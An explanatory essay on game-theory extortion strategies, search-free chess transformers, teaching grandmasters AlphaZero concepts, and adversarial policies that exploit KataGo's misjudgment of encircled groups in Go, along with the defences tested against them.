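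In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze found the same pattern with the strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but two players using it earn only 2 each, while two players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 each. Win-stay, lose-shift took over simulated populations of 1,024 players. A tournament that Stewart and Plotkin held in 2012 had a similar result. Dyson noted on Edge that an extorting strategy won many matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches and scored highly.

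Extorters do better among players who cooperate unconditionally. With the scores above, a population of these two types settles at four extorters for every five cooperators, and everyone averages 2.52. But a newcomer who always defects would average 3.22, so the mixture doesn't last once other types can appear.

Adami and Hintze also considered players who can recognise their own kind, either by a visible tag or by testing the opponent with particular moves. Such players could cooperate with each other and still control everyone else's score. In one example, they drive out unconditional defectors if they initially make up more than a fifth of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be brief, because other players can copy the tag or learn to recognise types themselves.

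In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 that started with extorters evolved towards generous strategies like those in the student experiments. A generous player never outscores its opponent, but two generous players earn the full reward for cooperation. A strategy can be too generous, though. Suppose the opponent falls short of the full reward by a share *g* of the generous player's shortfall. If selection is weak, the strategy can resist every possible rival in a population of *N* only if *g* is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1), which is about 0.51 for 100 players. A strategy as generous as the students' strongly generous opponent, with *g* at one third, would not meet this condition, but one like the mildly generous program, with *g* at two thirds, would.

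Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found two cases where extortion does not fail. In very small populations, of up to about ten players in their simulations, extorters can persist because outscoring a neighbour matters more than earning a lot. The other case is a game between two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live in it, where extorters never have to play each other. If the microbes evolve faster, they adapt to the hosts by cooperating, and the hosts end up with more than 90 percent of the surplus. Hosts that evolved quickly would lose this advantage, because once the microbes always cooperated, a host could do even better by always defecting, and the microbes would then gain nothing by cooperating.

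## Copying chess and Go strategies found by machines

The extorter's strategy can be written down as four probabilities, but Go (with about 10^172 possible positions) and chess both have far too many positions to list a move for each one. Someone who copies a strong player in either game soon reaches a position that the player never showed them.

Copying can still work if the new position is similar enough to the examples, or if a short rule covers it. But it should fail when a small difference between two positions reverses the result and a player has to calculate several moves ahead to see that. Chess and Go are good for testing this because researchers can compare a copied move with the move a program chooses by calculating.

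### A network trained on a chess program's evaluations

Chess programs such as Stockfish, one of the strongest, choose moves by searching through possible moves, the replies to them and so on, and evaluating the positions they reach. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could learn to give the same evaluations without searching. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, which would have taken one computer about 24 years.

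They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To choose a move, the program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest estimate, without working through the opponent's replies.

The network can't have learned to play well just by memorising positions. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 chess puzzles were also in the training data, yet the largest network got every move right in 95.4 percent of the puzzles. Stockfish did so in 99.8 percent. But the network did need a wide range of examples. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, the bigger networks fitted those games too closely. Accuracy on the puzzles improved as the researchers added more games.

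In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People often resign lost games, while programs play on, so the network has to complete the win. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit mistakes that people miss. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right, but experienced players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder.

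A tournament between programs shows more clearly what the network lacks. In the tournament's rating system, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. The table also includes AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained by having it play itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design.

| | Network alone | With search | Difference |
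|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruoss and colleagues' network, compared with Stockfish** | 2299 | 2711 | 412 |
| **AlphaZero** | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| **Leela Chess Zero** | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |

The programs differ in their training and in the information they get about earlier moves in a game, so comparisons between rows are rough. But in every row, the player that searches is 400 to 500 points ahead. With a 412-point lead, Stockfish should score about 91 percent against the network that learned from it.

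The network's strength also depends on what it copies. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained one network on Stockfish's evaluations and another only on its chosen moves, with the same number of examples. The first was about 250 points stronger, probably because a chosen move doesn't show how good the alternatives were.

### Where the chess network fails

Some of the network's failures come from missing information. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so it can't predict this kind of draw. It also has trouble finishing won games. The training data gave every position with a forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, whether the checkmate took three moves or five, so the network could keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them.

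Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to deal with the second problem. When the network gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99 percent, and Stockfish's evaluation matched, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The network's results therefore depend slightly on search.

The tactical blunders are a different kind of failure. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board, and the opponent trapped the bishop with a single pawn move. Checking the opponent's replies would have revealed the danger. Applying a rule such as "don't let your bishop get trapped" requires working out which captures lead to a trap.

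The network also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, the rules are almost the same as in ordinary chess, but the back-row pieces start in a random order. A smaller version of the network, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the drop is only approximate. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the new positions were too different from the training data for the network to handle.

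Later networks play better without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a network designed for playing strength rather than trained to copy Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks outperform theirs at a similar size while using less computation. In one position, Monroe's network found the only move that saved the game, which set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through. A fortress is hard to recognise by calculation alone because the attacker can keep making harmless moves for a long time, so recognising the pattern can be more useful than looking further ahead.

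*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used a newer version of Stockfish to train another network that plays without search, and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. Compositionality here means combining familiar parts in new ways, which would help a network trained by copying handle positions unlike its examples. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a recent Leela network that chooses each move in a single pass. The network won all five games against a human rated above 2100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since grandmasters need a rating of at least 2500, but it shows that the network can play whole games well without search.

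### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A person can't copy millions of evaluations and needs to learn from a few examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that strong players didn't already use and could learn. They called these ideas concepts and represented each one as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. They found and selected the concepts in four steps:

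1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* that satisfied *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity in the preferred and rejected sequences. For some concepts the inequality was reversed, because the preferred moves avoided something. Among the directions that qualified, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, to leave out irrelevant activity.
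3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They compared how well AlphaZero's games and human games could account for each remaining concept, and kept those that AlphaZero's games explained better. This removed another 27.1 percent.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts were kept. In the third step, the earlier version of AlphaZero improved more on new examples of a concept after studying that concept than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific to the concept.

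Schut and colleagues then worked with four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the main variations from its search. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages correspond to these scores, which don't identify the players:

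| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that they learned the concepts. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues ruled out that explanation for the earlier version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters.

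One concept in the puzzles was improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square from which a pawn would drive it away, then to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around the black king, allowing a later queen sacrifice. The grandmaster missed all four of the first puzzles on this concept but solved two of the four new ones.

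Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected its pawn advance because Black could defend the extra material with a rook. AlphaZero's calculation went several moves further and showed that the rook would be badly placed. The general idea that space can be worth more than material didn't settle whether it was in this position. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept might just take more examples to learn. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so recognising an idea wasn't always enough to make them trust it.

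### Human Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They found that the professionals' decisions improved significantly after programs surpassed people, and they argue that new ideas spread from machines to people, who then developed further ideas of their own.

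This evidence comes from real games on a much larger scale than the chess study, but it can't show exactly what caused the improvement. Players may have memorised the moves a program plays most often, learned principles that apply elsewhere, or changed how they trained. The measure also favours imitation, because when a program rates the moves, players who copy similar programs will score better even in positions that those programs evaluate wrongly.

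### A weak player that beats a strong searcher

Go programs badly misjudge some positions. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

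KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, the adversary predicted each reply by running KataGo's network without KataGo's own search. This made the simulation incomplete, but simulating the full search at every step would have multiplied the computation by the amount of search KataGo used.

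The adversary sometimes failed to win because it did not simulate KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues found five games in which it made a mistake from a winning position. When the adversary simulated ten steps of KataGo's search, it found the right move in two of the five positions. It needed 100,000 steps to do so in all five. KataGo was using a million steps per move, so a partial simulation was enough in these positions.

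A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while some of the adversary's stray stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would usually treat those stones as captured, but under the rules for computer play, territory containing them didn't count for KataGo. The adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when doing so couldn't change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

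They trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness that didn't depend on passing. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo examines during its search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
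| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet a Go novice on the research team beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the adversary online, where it earned a novice-level rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games.

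KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves using KataGo's network. But it also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much.

### The error about encircled groups

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it's too late to save the ring, and the adversary captures enough stones at once to decide the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often revises this estimate only one move before the capture.

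More search helps, but it doesn't reliably correct the error. Wang and colleagues examined ten board positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five board positions from games in which KataGo had searched a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion. The adversary that trained against stronger search also created traps that took longer to complete, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them.

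Calculation does not always correct a misleading pattern. A human player can see that the ring needs empty points around it or some other way to escape, and can defend it in time. KataGo's search starts from a network that treats the ring as safe, so it devotes too little computation to the moves that would show the ring can be captured.

### A person who copied the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. It takes four steps:

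1. Place a group of stones that KataGo will want to surround.
2. Let KataGo surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
3. Surround the ring from outside, while securing enough territory elsewhere to win after the capture.
4. Make the capture certain before KataGo defends.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online server KGS. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In other games, he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while each searched 100,000 positions per move.

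The attack was much harder to find than to carry out. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, while Pelrine needed only the game records and his knowledge of Go. He still had to adapt the plan to each game and handle the local fights, so a beginner who memorised the four steps might not do as well. But he didn't need to calculate KataGo's response to every possible move, because it made the same mistake in many different positions.

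Pelrine's version also worked better than the original against other programs. Without further training, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. The adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's moves, even though these opponents often played differently. Other people have since beaten both programs and several more with the attack. Human players could apply the idea without relying on the exact replies the adversary had learned to expect.

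### Training programs to resist it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to correct the error by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning reliably, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against an improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained an adversary to beat the latest KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's weakness came from its type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small areas, and its developer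 had suggested that this might make large rings hard to assess. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

| Defence | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples of the attack, version from May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **A different type of network** | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table still won by capturing rings. The vision transformer result shows that the convolutional network isn't the only cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is a likelier cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to defend a ring. They didn't test this directly.

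The second defence shows most clearly that KataGo learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covered them all. After each round of training, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, and all the earlier ones, when it used at least 16 visits. Yet the next adversary could win by changing the size or location of the ring or the stones inside it. To human players, these changes are minor and make the attack no harder to defend against.

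The defences increased the computation needed for a successful attack. A separate adversary, trained from an early version of the original adversary, won 81 percent of games against the program from the ninth round at 512 visits, a setting at which the program is superhuman. Training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program. But it won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, while the final adversary from the nine rounds, which had more training, could still win at much higher visit counts.

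Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually provide enough varied examples to cover the remaining rings. The program could also keep learning while opponents search for its weaknesses. Their adversaries, like Wang and colleagues', trained against fixed copies of the program, which let the adversaries test the same mistake repeatedly without the program learning from its losses.
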